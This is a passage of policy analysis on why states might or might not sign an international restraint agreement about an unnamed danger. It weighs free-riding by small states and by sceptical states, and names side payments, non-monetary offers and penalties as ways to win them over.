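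The reply is convincing for a state that takes the danger seriously and whose refusal would wreck the agreement. Such a state gets the other countries' restraint only by signing, so B is large. The reply is much weaker for a small state, which would enjoy most of that restraint whether or not it signed. It also fails for a state that thinks the danger is exaggerated, because that state would see little benefit in anyone's restraint and a great loss in its own. To persuade either kind of state to sign, the other parties would have to pay for some of U without any accounts from which to calculate it, offer something other than money, or penalize states that stay out.
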